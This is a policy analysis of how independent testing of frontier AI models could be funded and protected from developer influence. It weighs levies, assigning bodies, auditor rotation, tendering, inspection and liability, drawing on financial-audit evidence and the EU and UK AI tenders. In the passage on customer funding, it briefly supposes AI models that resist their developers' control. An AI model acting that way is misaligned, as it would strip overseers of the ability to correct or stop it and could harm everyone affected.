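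In June 2023 the regulator kept the six-year rule for the time being because it decided it had too little data to judge it. Asia Economy's *Decision to Maintain Current Periodic Auditor Appointment System* reports that about half of listed companies had designated auditors by then. The regulator thought this was too many because it weakened competition on quality and let auditors demand too much. It planned to abolish some of the other grounds for designation and set up a neutral body to settle disputes between auditors and companies.

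Opinions of designated auditors depend partly on who pays for the audit and who relies on it. In a survey of 156 newly designated companies, respondents complained of high fees and little improvement in quality. Foreign investment banks, domestic pension funds and credit rating agencies were more positive, according to Asia Economy's *FSS Notifies Designated Auditors to 1,469 Companies*. An AI levy would probably divide developers and their customers in the same way.

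### What a levy on developers would cost

The most detailed funding plan for AI auditing comes from a July 2025 Tech Policy Press article by Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to a common fund, or roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, which the article compares with the audit fees of large American companies. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, decide which testers qualify, and choose and pay them.

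Suppose three developers spend $100 billion a year between them and pay 0.05% of it into the fund.

| Developer | Yearly capital spending | Levy at 0.05% | Cost of testing its models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $80 billion | $40 million | $16 million |
| Medium | $15 billion | $7.5 million | $14 million |
| Small | $5 billion | $2.5 million | $10 million |
| Total | $100 billion | $50 million | $40 million |

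The remaining $10 million pays for backchecks and the fund's own staff. The large developer pays $24 million more than its tests cost, while the small one gets a $10 million test for $2.5 million. The large developer may call this unfair, but splitting the bill equally would make it harder for small companies to compete with large ones. Each of the three developers would pay about $16.7 million, which is 0.33% of the small developer's spending and 0.02% of the large one's.

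Each developer owes the same amount whatever the testers find, so none can reward a tester with a higher fee or punish one by cancelling a contract. But the large developer supplies 80% of the fund. If contributions were voluntary, it could put pressure on the whole fund, rather than just one tester, because its withdrawal would leave $10 million to pay for $50 million of work. Developers therefore need to have a legal duty to contribute, or at least binding commitments that last several years.

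A levy on capital spending would also miss companies that rent their computing power. A developer that rents $10 billion of computing power a year from a cloud company to train its models may have little capital spending, so the cloud company would pay much of the levy. A levy on the total cost of computing power for frontier models, including both owned and rented computing, would be fairer, although companies might argue over which computing counts.

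The proposed rate may also be too low. It would raise $50 million a year from the three developers in the example, while Anthropic and Accenture plan to invest $400 million a year in embedded evaluation. Matching that amount would require a levy of 0.4%, eight times the proposed rate. The comparison is rough because not all of the companies' investment would go to testing Anthropic's models, but a $50 million fund could not pay for embedded teams on that scale at several companies.

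The six companies in the accord could start a small fund without waiting for a law. The Tech Policy Press plan suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provide the initial money. A developer could show it is serious about independence by paying several years' contributions in advance and giving up any say over who tests its systems.

### Other sources of money

A pooled fund could also take donations, so donors could not favour a particular tester. According to Tech Policy Press, philanthropy is too unpredictable and too small to support the field on its own. Donors with shares in AI companies could still influence the fund, though less than they could influence a tester that relied on them for a third of its income.

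*Customers* want to know whether a model is safe, but each would prefer that someone else pay for the test. Suppose a test costs $1 million and would be worth $50,000 to each of 100 hospitals. It would be worth $5 million to them together, but no single hospital would buy it. A purchasing group or a small charge on every contract could solve this. But the hospitals would pay for tests of medical errors and have little reason to fund a search for models that resist their developers' control, even though such models could harm everyone.

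An *insurer* has a stronger reason to want an accurate test because it pays when something goes wrong, but it too would care mainly about the harms its policies cover.

*Governments* can test models themselves using tax money, so the tester doesn't need fees from developers. Stein and colleagues compared nine audit systems, including those for aircraft, nuclear cybersecurity and medical software. Public bodies were more involved where possible harm to outsiders was high, risks were uncertain, information was sensitive, and companies' claims were expensive to verify. In aviation, for instance, public bodies help to design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence under government supervision.

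On this basis, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical model evaluations, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Under public supervision, private testers could handle governance and security audits, as well as tests that need only the model's outputs. Public money and industry fees would pay for this. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees, according to a rough estimate based on other industries. The study did not measure whether this division of work produces better findings.

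Public testers can also miss important faults. Raji and colleagues point out that an American government institute regularly tested facial recognition software for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. After researchers outside government drew attention to the problem, the institute found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Testers can overlook such a problem without being bribed or pressured, which is a good reason to let several kinds of testers examine a model even if the government pays for all of them.

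### Whether buyers should pay

Having buyers pay may not fix a market in which sellers pay their own testers. *Certification and Market Transparency* (2017), by the economists Stahl and Strausz, compares a market in which the seller buys a certificate with one in which the buyer does, and finds that buyers learn more when the seller pays.

Suppose a safe system is worth $10 million to a customer, an unsafe one is worth nothing, and either sells for $8 million if the customer believes it is safe. A perfectly accurate test costs $500,000. If developers pay for testing, the developer of a safe system will buy the test because the certificate lets it charge $8 million. The developer of an unsafe system can't get a certificate, so customers know to avoid any system without one.

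If the customer pays $500,000 for a test that saves $8 million when the system is unsafe, testing is worthwhile only if more than one claim in 16 is false. If every customer tested, no developer would lie, but then customers would have no reason to keep paying for tests. The market therefore settles where some developers lie and customers test only some of the time.

Stahl and Strausz's argument assumes that certifiers are honest, whoever pays them. If a seller can get a certificate for an unsafe system by choosing a lenient tester, customers can no longer trust that certified systems are safe. Having someone else choose the tester can keep the advantage that Stahl and Strausz identified, because the developer can still apply for a test and pay for it. For example, a developer confident in its safety work could ask for an audit at AAL-2 instead of AAL-1 without choosing who carried it out.

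Their model also concerns what buyers learn before they buy, but much of the possible harm from frontier AI would fall on people who never bought anything. Neither the developer nor the customer has enough reason to pay for tests that protect those people. For those risks, a compulsory levy is better than voluntary payment by either side.

### Matching testers to the work

Random assignment can give a tester a job it cannot do well. If five testers qualify in general but only two understand biosecurity, a random draw gives the biosecurity work to one that doesn't 60% of the time.

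Korea's old method of matching auditors with companies shows that an administrative rule can be crude. The regulator ranked audit firms by a score based mainly on size, ranked companies by assets, and paired the two lists from the top. This made the result hard to predict or manipulate, but it took little account of whether an auditor knew the industry. In July 2026 the regulator proposed letting mid-sized firms with top marks for quality audit large listed companies, according to Asia Economy's *Mid-Sized Accounting Firms with High Audit Quality to Be Allowed to Audit*. Previously only the biggest firms could receive those assignments.

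An assigning body for AI should therefore match testers by skill before choosing among them at random. Stein and colleagues suggest a pool of private auditors from which a public body appoints firms according to their expertise. The body could divide a developer's audit into parts, such as biosecurity, monitoring and deception, and draw at random from the testers qualified for each. If only two testers qualified for a part, the developer could guess who might come but couldn't choose between them. The developer should be able to object to a tester that lacks the necessary skills or has a conflict of interest, but someone else should decide whether the objection is valid, so that developers can't use objections to get the tester they want.

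For some work, only one organisation may be good enough. The appointing body would then have to choose that organisation every time, and might pay a second team to work alongside it and learn. A tender could also help the body compare skills, provided the developer didn't judge the bids.

### Keeping the assigning body honest

When an outside body assigns testers, it takes over the developer's power to reward them, so developers would have good reason to try to influence it. If developers appointed its board, the body could quietly stop assigning testers who wrote harsh reports. A government agency might do the same if its minister had promised that the country would lead the world in AI. Testers would soon learn which kinds of reports brought them more work, even though no developer paid them directly.

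Some protections are fairly simple. Customers, insurers and independent experts could hold most of the seats on the board, with developers limited to an advisory role. The body could publish its lists of qualified testers and its reasons for removing any. Software could make the final draw, as in Gujarat, so that no official could favour a tester. The Tech Policy Press plan also includes a protected channel for testers to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate.

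The assigning body can also fail if it has too little money. If its budget depends on a yearly vote, a government can weaken testing by cutting the budget without changing the law. A levy set in law is safer, and a reserve equal to a year's spending ($50 million in the example) would let testing continue during a dispute over payment. If the body still ran short, it would do better to test fewer models thoroughly and name those it had not tested than to halve every test.

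Testers that are sure of getting assignments may also become lazy, which was the complaint about Korean auditors before 1984. The assigning body can respond by giving more work to testers that do better in backchecks. Korea's regulator has adopted part of this idea. It says accounting firms that send underqualified teams will be assigned fewer companies the following year. Because there are so few frontier testers, an AI body could shift work between them only gradually.

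## Rotation and competitive tendering

Rotation and competitive tendering can leave a developer free to choose its tester while reducing its power to reward one. Under *rotation*, the testing firm or its lead staff must change after a set period, which limits how much future business a tester can protect by writing a favorable report. Under *competitive tendering*, the buyer invites bids and scores them on published criteria, which makes it harder to pick a tester just for being lenient. Both have long been used in financial auditing, with mixed results.

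### How a time limit changes V

Under the ten-year limit in the EU's Digital Services Act, the auditor in the earlier example, which earns $0.5 million of profit a year, still has $4.5 million in future profit from that client to lose after its first year. This falls to $2.5 million after year five and to nothing by the final report. If one false pass in ten comes to light, exposure must cost the auditor more than $45 million to deter a false pass in the first report, while any cost is enough to deter one in the last. Ten years is also a very long time in AI. A tester that Anthropic hired when it was founded in 2021 would not yet have reached the limit.

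A shorter limit lowers V sooner, but each newcomer has to learn the developer's systems. The table uses the earlier assumption that this costs $400,000.

| Longest term | V after the first report | Average V over the term | Learning cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $0 | $0 | $400,000 |
| 3 years | $1 million | $0.5 million | $133,000 |
| 5 years | $2 million | $1 million | $80,000 |
| 10 years | $4.5 million | $2.25 million | $40,000 |

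New testers also miss faults that experienced ones would find. If a tester finds 60% of serious faults in its first year and 80% in later years, a series of testers serving three years each will find about 73% on average, while a permanent tester will find 80% after its first year. Rotation still brings more faults to light if the three-year testers report everything and the permanent tester withholds more than one in twelve of the faults it finds. Nobody knows how much new AI testers miss or how much permanent ones would withhold, so it is hard to say what term would be best.

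A ten-year limit does not guarantee a tester ten years of work. The developer can usually dismiss the tester in year two, and that threat makes V large. If the tester instead has a three-year contract that the developer can neither cancel nor renew, V is zero from the first day, counting only testing fees. Other business can still keep V above zero, because a consultancy may hope to sell the developer something else once it has stopped testing and the rules against side business no longer apply.

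Rotation also raises p, the chance that a false pass comes to light, because a successor will soon examine the same systems and may find what the last tester left out. If rotation raised p from 10% to 30%, the loss needed to deter a tester with $2.5 million at stake from giving a false pass would fall from $25 million to about $8.3 million.

Replacing only the lead staff is cheaper than replacing the firm. The firm's V doesn't change, since it keeps the client, but the lead has less to lose, and friendships with the client's staff are broken up. The new lead can read the old one's files and ask colleagues what they mean, but works for the same firm and may not want to embarrass it by saying that last year's report was wrong.

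### The rules for financial auditors

In 2014 the European Union adopted rules requiring listed companies, banks and insurers to rotate both their audit firms and the partners in charge. A firm must leave after ten years and stay away for four, and the partners must change at least every seven years and stay away for three. A member state can let a firm stay for up to 20 years if the company puts the audit out to tender, or 24 if the company hires two firms for a joint audit. A company choosing a new auditor must normally run a tender, and its audit committee must put forward at least two candidates and say which it prefers and why.

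In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit to change every five years, but it did not require companies to change audit firms. Congress asked what is now the Government Accountability Office to study whether firms should rotate too. Its 2003 report concluded that mandatory firm rotation might not be the most efficient way to strengthen independence. Nearly all of the largest audit firms estimated that a first-year audit would cost over 20% more than a later one. The firms had an obvious interest in giving a high estimate, though it is not implausible.

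The American audit regulator raised the idea of firm rotation again in 2011. Companies and audit firms objected strongly, the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 in 2013 to forbid it, and the regulator dropped the project.

### Whether rotation improved audits

Italy has the longest record, having required listed companies to rotate their audit firms since 1975. For most of that time, a company could renew its auditor's three-year term twice, for a maximum of nine years. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, 2016) compared auditors in their first two terms, when they hoped for renewal, with auditors in their third, when they could not be renewed. It found that auditors were more conservative in the third term, as the honest-reporting condition would predict.

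A second Italian study is less favourable. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) found that companies' reported earnings were of lower quality in the first three years after a change of auditor than in later years. New auditors charged about 16% less than normal even though they worked more hours, then raised their fees by more than enough to recover the discount. Departing auditors charged about 7% more than normal in their last year.

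Both studies found that audits improved towards the end of an auditor's time with a company. The reasons are hard to separate, because an auditor in its eighth year knows the company well and also has little future business to protect. The studies also don't show whether Italy was better off with rotation, since every listed company had to rotate.

Italy also had the best-known case of rotation failing. When the dairy company Parmalat reached the nine-year limit in 1999, Deloitte replaced Grant Thornton as its main auditor, but Grant Thornton's Italian firm went on auditing some of its subsidiaries. One of these, Bonlat, claimed to have nearly €4 billion in a bank account that did not exist. Parmalat collapsed in December 2003. An AI developer could weaken rotation in the same way by replacing its main tester but letting the old one keep part of the work where the old tester had already missed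 something.

The evidence on rotating partners conflicts more directly. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) used unusually good data from China on companies' profits before and after the audit, which show when an auditor made a company correct its figures. Corrections were significantly more common in a departing partner's final year and in the new partner's first. The first-year increase suggests that new partners catch errors their predecessors missed. The final-year increase suggests that departing partners fix problems before a successor can see their work, although they may also have less reason to please the client.

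*On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021) used data from the American audit regulator and found little evidence that a new partner's fresh look improved audits, and none that quality declined the longer a partner stayed. Audit firms seemed to work hard to prevent disruption when partners changed, which may have hidden both the harms and the benefits of rotation. The Chinese study measured something closer to what auditors do. American auditors also faced tougher inspections and lawsuits, so they may have been less lenient to begin with, leaving less for rotation to correct. AI testers currently face neither, which makes the Chinese result somewhat more relevant to them.

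### Scoring the bids

In a typical tender, each bidder submits a price and a plan. The buyer scores the plan for quality and converts the price into a score, often by dividing the lowest bid by the bidder's price and multiplying by 100. It then combines the two scores using weights it announced in advance.

Suppose bidder A asks for $1.0 million and scores 60 for quality, while bidder B asks for $1.6 million and scores 90. A's price score is 100 and B's is 62.5.

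| Weight on price | Bidder A | Bidder B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 60 = 84 | 0.6 × 62.5 + 0.4 × 90 = 73.5 | A |
| 20% | 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60 = 68 | 0.2 × 62.5 + 0.8 × 90 = 84.5 | B |

The winner changes when price counts for about 44% of the total score, so by choosing the weight on price, the buyer largely decides what kind of tester it will get before it opens any bids.

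Another weakness of the formula is that a losing bid can change who wins. With price weighted at 50%, A beats B by 80 to 76.25. If a third bidder then offers to do the work for $0.5 million with a plan that deserves 15 for quality, it sets a new lowest price, and A's price score drops to 50 and B's to about 31. B now wins with 60.6, ahead of the newcomer with 57.5 and A with 55. B could arrange such a bid through a friendly company. The buyer can prevent this by rejecting any bid below a minimum quality mark before calculating the price scores.

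If the developer marks the bids, a tester that wants to win again in three years has the same reason to please it as one hoping for a simple renewal. The developer can also reward leniency through the criteria, for example by giving points for "a collaborative approach". Tenders also encourage low-balling, because testers compete on price. Someone other than the developer should set the weights and mark the bids, and past reports should count for more than promises, since any competent bidder can write a plan that sounds thorough.

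### English local audit

A tender can damage a market even when the buyer is independent of the organisations under audit, as happened in England. Until 2015 the Audit Commission, a public body, appointed the auditors of councils, police forces and similar bodies. The government abolished it, partly to save money. Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA), a company set up by the councils' association, took over buying audits. Councils could have hired their own auditors, but 98% of eligible bodies joined PSAA's scheme.

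Fees were already falling before PSAA's first big tender in 2017. The Audit Commission cut its standard fees by 40% in 2012–13, after handing its own audit work to private firms, and many bodies got another 25% cut in 2015–16. The 2017 tender gave price and quality equal weight and led to a further cut of 23%. A council that received all three cuts would have paid about £35,000 for an audit that once cost £100,000. The new contracts ran for five years, starting with the 2018–19 accounts.

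| Accounts for | Deadline for the audit | Finished on time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | 31 July 2018 | 87% |
| 2018–19 | 31 July 2019 | 57% |
| 2019–20 | 30 November 2020 | 45% |
| 2020–21 | 30 September 2021 | 9% |
| 2021–22 | 30 November 2022 | 12% |
| 2022–23 | 30 September 2023 | 1% |

The deadlines moved, so the years are not exactly comparable. Low fees were also not the only cause. The pandemic slowed everyone down, regulators demanded more work from auditors after several corporate scandals, councils' finances became more complicated, and too few accountants had the right experience. But a firm that had bid a low price for five years had little reason to move its scarce staff from private clients to councils. Tony Redmond, who reviewed the system for the government in 2020, concluded that fees were at least 25% lower than the work required.

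The government eventually cleared the backlog by setting a deadline of 13 December 2024 for all accounts up to 2022–23. Auditors declined to give an opinion in hundreds of audits because there was no time to do the work. For its next round of contracts, PSAA weighted quality at 80% and price at 20%. It still had trouble finding enough firms, and told councils to expect total fees to rise by about 150%.

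If bidders A and B had competed for these contracts, A would have won under PSAA's 2017 weights and B under its 2022 weights. But by 2022 some firms had left the market, and the rest could ask for much higher fees. A single large buyer can drive prices down for a few years but lose suppliers it later needs. Frontier AI testing has fewer suppliers than English local audit ever did, so a pooled fund that bought all its testing in one tender could do this damage faster. The fund could reduce the risk by buying some of the work each year and by giving the runner-up a smaller contract to keep its team together.

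### The European AI Office's tenders

The European AI Office has already bought evaluation work by tender. It needs the help because, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, just over 40 of its staff work in the safety unit. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* notice for the tender divides the work into six lots. Five lots cover one type of risk each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; harmful manipulation; and "sociotechnical" risks (harms to society). The sixth is for software to test AI agents.

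The winning bidders work for the AI Office, not for developers. They run workshops, brief officials on new developments, carry out complex evaluations on request and help the Office work out how each risk might arise. They also write new tests that only the Commission can see, so developers cannot train their models on them. In effect, the AI Office is buying a way to check what developers and their chosen testers tell it.

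The budget is small. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put it at €9,080,000 for all six lots, including up to €1.8 million for the CBRN lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) announced that a group led by FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, had won that lot. The group includes SecureBio, SaferAI and three subcontractors: the research centre GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp. The contract lasts three years, so the six organisations will share at most about €600,000 a year, while Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend several hundred times as much.

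Technopolis Group, a consultancy, won the work on sociotechnical risks with partners including the Dutch research organisation TNO, Algorithm Audit, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. Its contract runs to the end of 2028. Technopolis had earlier helped the AI Office prepare the code of practice for general-purpose AI, so it already knew the buyer and the rules. That experience helps qualify it for the work, but this kind of advantage also lets incumbents keep winning contracts.

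Some testers work on more than one lot or for more than one client. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot. SecureBio (2026) describes the CBRN work as its second major government contract for such evaluations, after one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. SecureBio also tests for Anthropic, which the AI Office regulates, and METR works with both developers and the AI Office. Government income makes these organisations less dependent on any one developer. But a tester that has approved a developer's safeguards might later have to help a regulator judge them, so these contracts should require the tester to leave that case to someone else.

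The Commission's notice gives no weights for price and quality, which buyers often put in separate tender documents. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities of AI* (2025) is the award notice for a similar contract, to support the UK AI Security Institute with research and evaluations. It gave quality a weight of 70%, price 20% and "social value", meaning wider benefits to the community, 10%. Under these weights, bidder B would have beaten bidder A by 13.5 points if both had scored the same for social value.

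Rethink Priorities UK, a research organisation, won the contract, which is worth £5 million, double the initial estimate. There were 18 bids, 13 of them from small and medium-sized organisations. This suggests that many organisations want to do AI evaluation work, but it doesn't show that all 18 could have examined a frontier developer from the inside. More specialised work can attract almost no competition. SaferAI was the only bidder to review the AI Security Institute's methods of assessing risk, for about £64,000, according to a notice on Find a Tender, the British government's procurement site. The stated reason was that competition was absent on technical grounds. With one bidder, a scoring formula doesn't help the buyer, who can only check that the price is reasonable and the work is good.

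The AI Office is also developing a way to score testers without considering price. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the Office presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. The proposal would score the outside evaluators that developers use on their qualifications and on their independence from the developer's management, money and operations. It should set a minimum for each score, because if the two are added together, a highly skilled tester that depends on the developer could score as well as an independent one of ordinary skill.

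### Changing testers at a frontier developer

Annual rotation would make little sense for embedded evaluators, who may need months to get started. If preparation takes four months, it takes up a third of a one-year term but only a ninth of a three-year term. Rotation also means the developer has to explain its secrets to more people, who can still leak them after they leave. Even with three-year terms, four organisations would have had inside access within a decade.

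GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter. This is compatible with rotation, because the assessment can continue while the people change. METR and Apollo Research each have about six people on their projects at Anthropic and OpenAI. If such a team replaced two members every six months, each would serve for 18 months, and four of the six would always have at least half a year's experience. Chiodo's worry about Friday drinks would remain, but the fixed terms would limit how settled any assessor became at the company.

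Staff rotation is easier for a large consultancy than for a small nonprofit, which may have only one person who understands a given kind of test. A small tester could let its specialist keep advising the team while someone else makes the final judgement. The AI Office has begun to consider such questions. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invites experts to a January workshop on embedded evaluation. Possible topics include rotating individual evaluators, cooling-off periods, and whether assessments should be continuous, periodic or for a fixed term.

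Tenders are also slow. Bids for the AI Office's contracts were due on 25 August 2025, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*, and Technopolis started work the following January. In the meantime, OpenAI and Anthropic released several new models. The White House accord leaves even less time. If a company opened a call for applicants on 3 December and kept it open for 20 business days, as the European code suggests, the call alone would take up almost every working day before the deadline.

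One solution is to approve a group of testers in advance and invite short bids from them when work comes up. The British contract used an arrangement like this. The AI Office's scores could eventually supply such a list, as long as new testers could join at any time. Otherwise the list would protect its original members from newer competitors.

The contract also needs to be flexible. A three-year contract that lists the exact tests to run will be out of date within months, and if the tester has to negotiate each change with the developer, the developer regains its influence. English councils' auditors had a milder version of this problem, since they had bid for one amount of work and then had to do more. It would be better to buy staff time at agreed rates and let the tester decide each quarter how to use it. The AI Office's contracts partly do this by including evaluations on demand.

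### Two testers at once

A developer could also employ two testers and replace them at different times. If each served four years and a new one arrived every two, there would always be a tester with at least two years' experience to help the newcomer get to know the developer. However, with a four-year ban on returning, as in European auditing, each developer would need at least four different organisations. If only five in the world were good enough, a single conflict of interest would leave no spare.

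For decades, France has generally required companies that publish accounts for a whole group to appoint two audit firms, normally for six-year terms. The firms divide the work, review each other's share and sign a joint report. An auditor who wants to do the client a favour therefore has to persuade a competitor to go along with it.

A second tester could raise p substantially. If it independently examined the same system and had an 80% chance of finding and reporting the fault, the loss needed to keep a tester with $2.5 million at stake honest would fall from $25 million to about $3.1 million. This reduction disappears if the two testers divide the work and never check each other, which is roughly what happens when a developer assigns deception testing to one and biosecurity testing to the other.

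The French evidence for joint audits is weaker than the theory. *Assessing France's Joint Audit Requirement* (Francis, Richard and Vanstraelen, 2009) found that companies with one of the four biggest audit firms among their auditors made fewer questionable upward adjustments to their profits than companies with none, and those with two made fewer still. But every company in the study had two auditors, so it could not compare joint audits with single ones, and companies that hire two big firms may be more careful anyway. *Are Joint Audits Associated with Higher Audit Fees?* (André, Broye and colleagues, 2016) compared France with Britain and Italy, where one auditor is normal. French companies paid higher fees, with no significant difference in the quality of their earnings. Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen (2017) studied Denmark, which stopped requiring joint audits in 2005, and also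 found higher fees under joint audit without clearly better quality.

One possible reason is that each auditor leaves the hard work to the other. *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2014) showed in a theoretical model that this can make an audit worse when a big firm is paired with a small one. The same could happen if a developer hired Accenture alongside a specialist with ten staff, and each assumed the other had checked the monitoring logs.

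The AI Evaluator Forum's letter calls for the testers at each developer to cover "a range of priority risk areas", which could still mean one tester per area, much as at OpenAI. Having two testers cover every area would be wasteful, and there are not enough people to do it. A cheaper arrangement is for each tester to repeat a random fifth of the other's work, with neither knowing in advance which part. If the repeat tests caught 80% of the faults in that part, p would rise from 10% to about 24%, and a loss of about $10 million would be enough.

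The testers also need a rule for disagreements. French auditors who cannot agree must set out their different opinions in the report. The Forum's letter would let evaluators do the same, and explain where they differ from the company's own employees. A compromise text would hide the disagreement from an insurer or regulator. The developer should also have to publish both reports, since otherwise a second tester would only make audit shopping easier.

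## Accreditation, liability and insurance for testers

The honest-reporting condition is p × L > V, where p is the probability that a false pass is exposed, L is the tester's loss if it is, and V is the value of the tester's future business with the developer. Rotation and tendering mainly reduce V. Regulators, courts and insurers can instead raise p or L, but most of their tools have a drawback in a field with so few testers.

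| Tool | Effect on the tester | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Entry standards | Exclude testers with little skill or little to lose | Make a small field smaller |
| Inspections and backchecks | Raise p | Inspectors need to see developers' secrets |
| Loss of licence | Raises L to the value of the licensed business | Regulators hesitate when nobody can take over the work |
| Lawsuits by relying parties | Raise L, and raise p because courts can demand documents | Take years, and a small tester cannot pay |
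| Insurance | Gives someone with money at stake a reason to check the work | May protect the tester from the cost of its own mistakes |

### What accreditation can check

*Accreditation* is formal recognition by another body that a tester is competent and impartial. A firm that certifies companies against ISO/IEC 42001, for example, can seek accreditation from a national body such as UKAS in Britain, which reviews the firm's procedures and staff and observes some of its audits. In 2025 ISO published a separate standard for such certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006. EU law generally allows each country only one accreditation body and forbids these bodies to compete, so a certifier cannot choose a more lenient one.

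Accreditation for frontier testing would have to be subject-specific, so an accreditor could approve a tester to evaluate models for biosecurity risks but not for deception. Desai points out that technical evaluators understand how models behave, while assurance professionals know how to examine a company's controls, and neither skill qualifies someone to assess everything. The accreditor should also test skill directly, because a large consultancy can produce impressive procedures more easily than a nonprofit with six good researchers.

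Entry standards seem to have improved financial auditing. *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 small auditors left the American market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 introduced registration and inspection. They tended to be the worse auditors, and the auditors who replaced them were more willing to warn that a client might fail. But thousands of accountants remained to take over the work. If a similar rule removed three of five frontier testers, developers would have trouble finding replacements.

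### How the American audit regulator inspects auditors

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of listed companies. Until then, accounting firms had reviewed each other. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors select some audits because they look risky and others at random. They read the auditors' files and question the staff to check whether the evidence supported the opinion.

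The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board publishes the serious deficiencies it finds in audits without naming the clients. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within a year. It can also fine auditors, bar individuals and revoke a firm's registration, after which the firm can no longer audit listed companies.

Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. A deficiency means the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion, though the accounts may still be correct. These rates overstate the problem across all audits, because inspectors look for risky ones to review.

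Several studies suggest that inspections improve audits. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) looked at foreign auditors of American-listed companies, comparing auditors who faced PCAOB inspection with those in countries that blocked it. Those facing inspection reported more weaknesses in clients' controls and warned more often that a client might fail. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that share prices responded more strongly to unexpected earnings news after inspections began, a sign that investors trusted the figures more.

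The published reports seem less useful to companies choosing an auditor. *Auditing the Auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) found no sign that clients treated the reports as a guide to audit quality, perhaps because the PCAOB withholds its criticisms of firms' quality controls. An inspector of AI testers that wanted to help customers choose between them would have to publish more.

Inspectors can substantially raise p, the probability that a false pass is discovered, by choosing carefully which reports to review. Suppose p is 10% without inspection, and a tester would keep $2.5 million of future business by issuing a false pass. To deter the tester, the loss it faces if caught must be at least $25 million. If inspectors review a random 10% of reports and recognise half of the false passes they see, p rises to 14.5% and the necessary loss falls to about $17 million. If they concentrate on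 risky cases, so that a false pass has a 40% chance of review, p rises to 28% and the necessary loss falls to about $9 million.

Inspecting a sample of testers' reports works only if testers can't predict which ones the inspectors will choose. KPMG hired former employees of the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, and used leaked lists of upcoming inspections to improve its files before the inspectors arrived. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019 for this and for cheating on staff exams.

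An AI inspector would need the tester's logs, its correspondence with the developer and a saved copy of the model. It could then repeat some of the tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, and see whether the developer had asked for changes to the conclusions. It would also need to read the passages the developer redacted. No other reader can check those passages, so inspection would probably add more to p in frontier testing than in financial auditing.

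A regulator can also weaken without any change in the law. Fees from public companies and broker-dealers fund the PCAOB, so it doesn't depend on the auditors it inspects for money, but the SEC must approve its budget. CFO Dive reports that the SEC cut the 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362 million, and the chair's pay by 52%. In April 2026 the new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, promised to modernise the inspections, according to Ho's *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Plans Overhaul of Audit Inspections to Protect Investors* (2026). The PCAOB has also proposed to stop inspecting some audits of broker-dealers, the Journal of Accountancy reports. It is too early to judge whether these changes will improve inspections or only reduce their cost.

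Auditors may be making fewer mistakes because they expect inspection, so a regulator that cuts inspections whenever it finds fewer problems may remove what was preventing them. This is a reason for some scepticism about the suggestion in the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget* that, if rising deficiency rates justified a larger budget and staff, falling rates should justify smaller ones.

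### PIP and the European certifiers

The sale of faulty breast implants by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) shows how an officially approved certifier can fail. In Europe, the maker of a medical device chooses and pays a *notified body*, a certifier designated by a national government, to check the device or the company's quality system. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier.

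For years, PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit in advance, which gave PIP's staff time to hide the industrial silicone. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010. By then, around 300,000 women had received PIP implants. A British review found that these implants were at least twice as likely to rupture as other brands.

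PIP deceived TÜV Rheinland, so the certifier probably did not knowingly pass implants that should have failed. But a certifier that depends on manufacturers for its fees has little reason to look for fraud. Purchase records could have shown that PIP was buying far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, although they had to act on evidence that a device might not meet the requirements.

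The court left it to national law to decide whether patients could claim compensation. German courts rejected the claim of the patient whose case had led to the ruling, while a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021, 11 years after the fraud came to light. Such delays reduce L. A tester that discounts future losses at 8% a year would treat a $50 million penalty 11 years away as a loss of about $21 million today.

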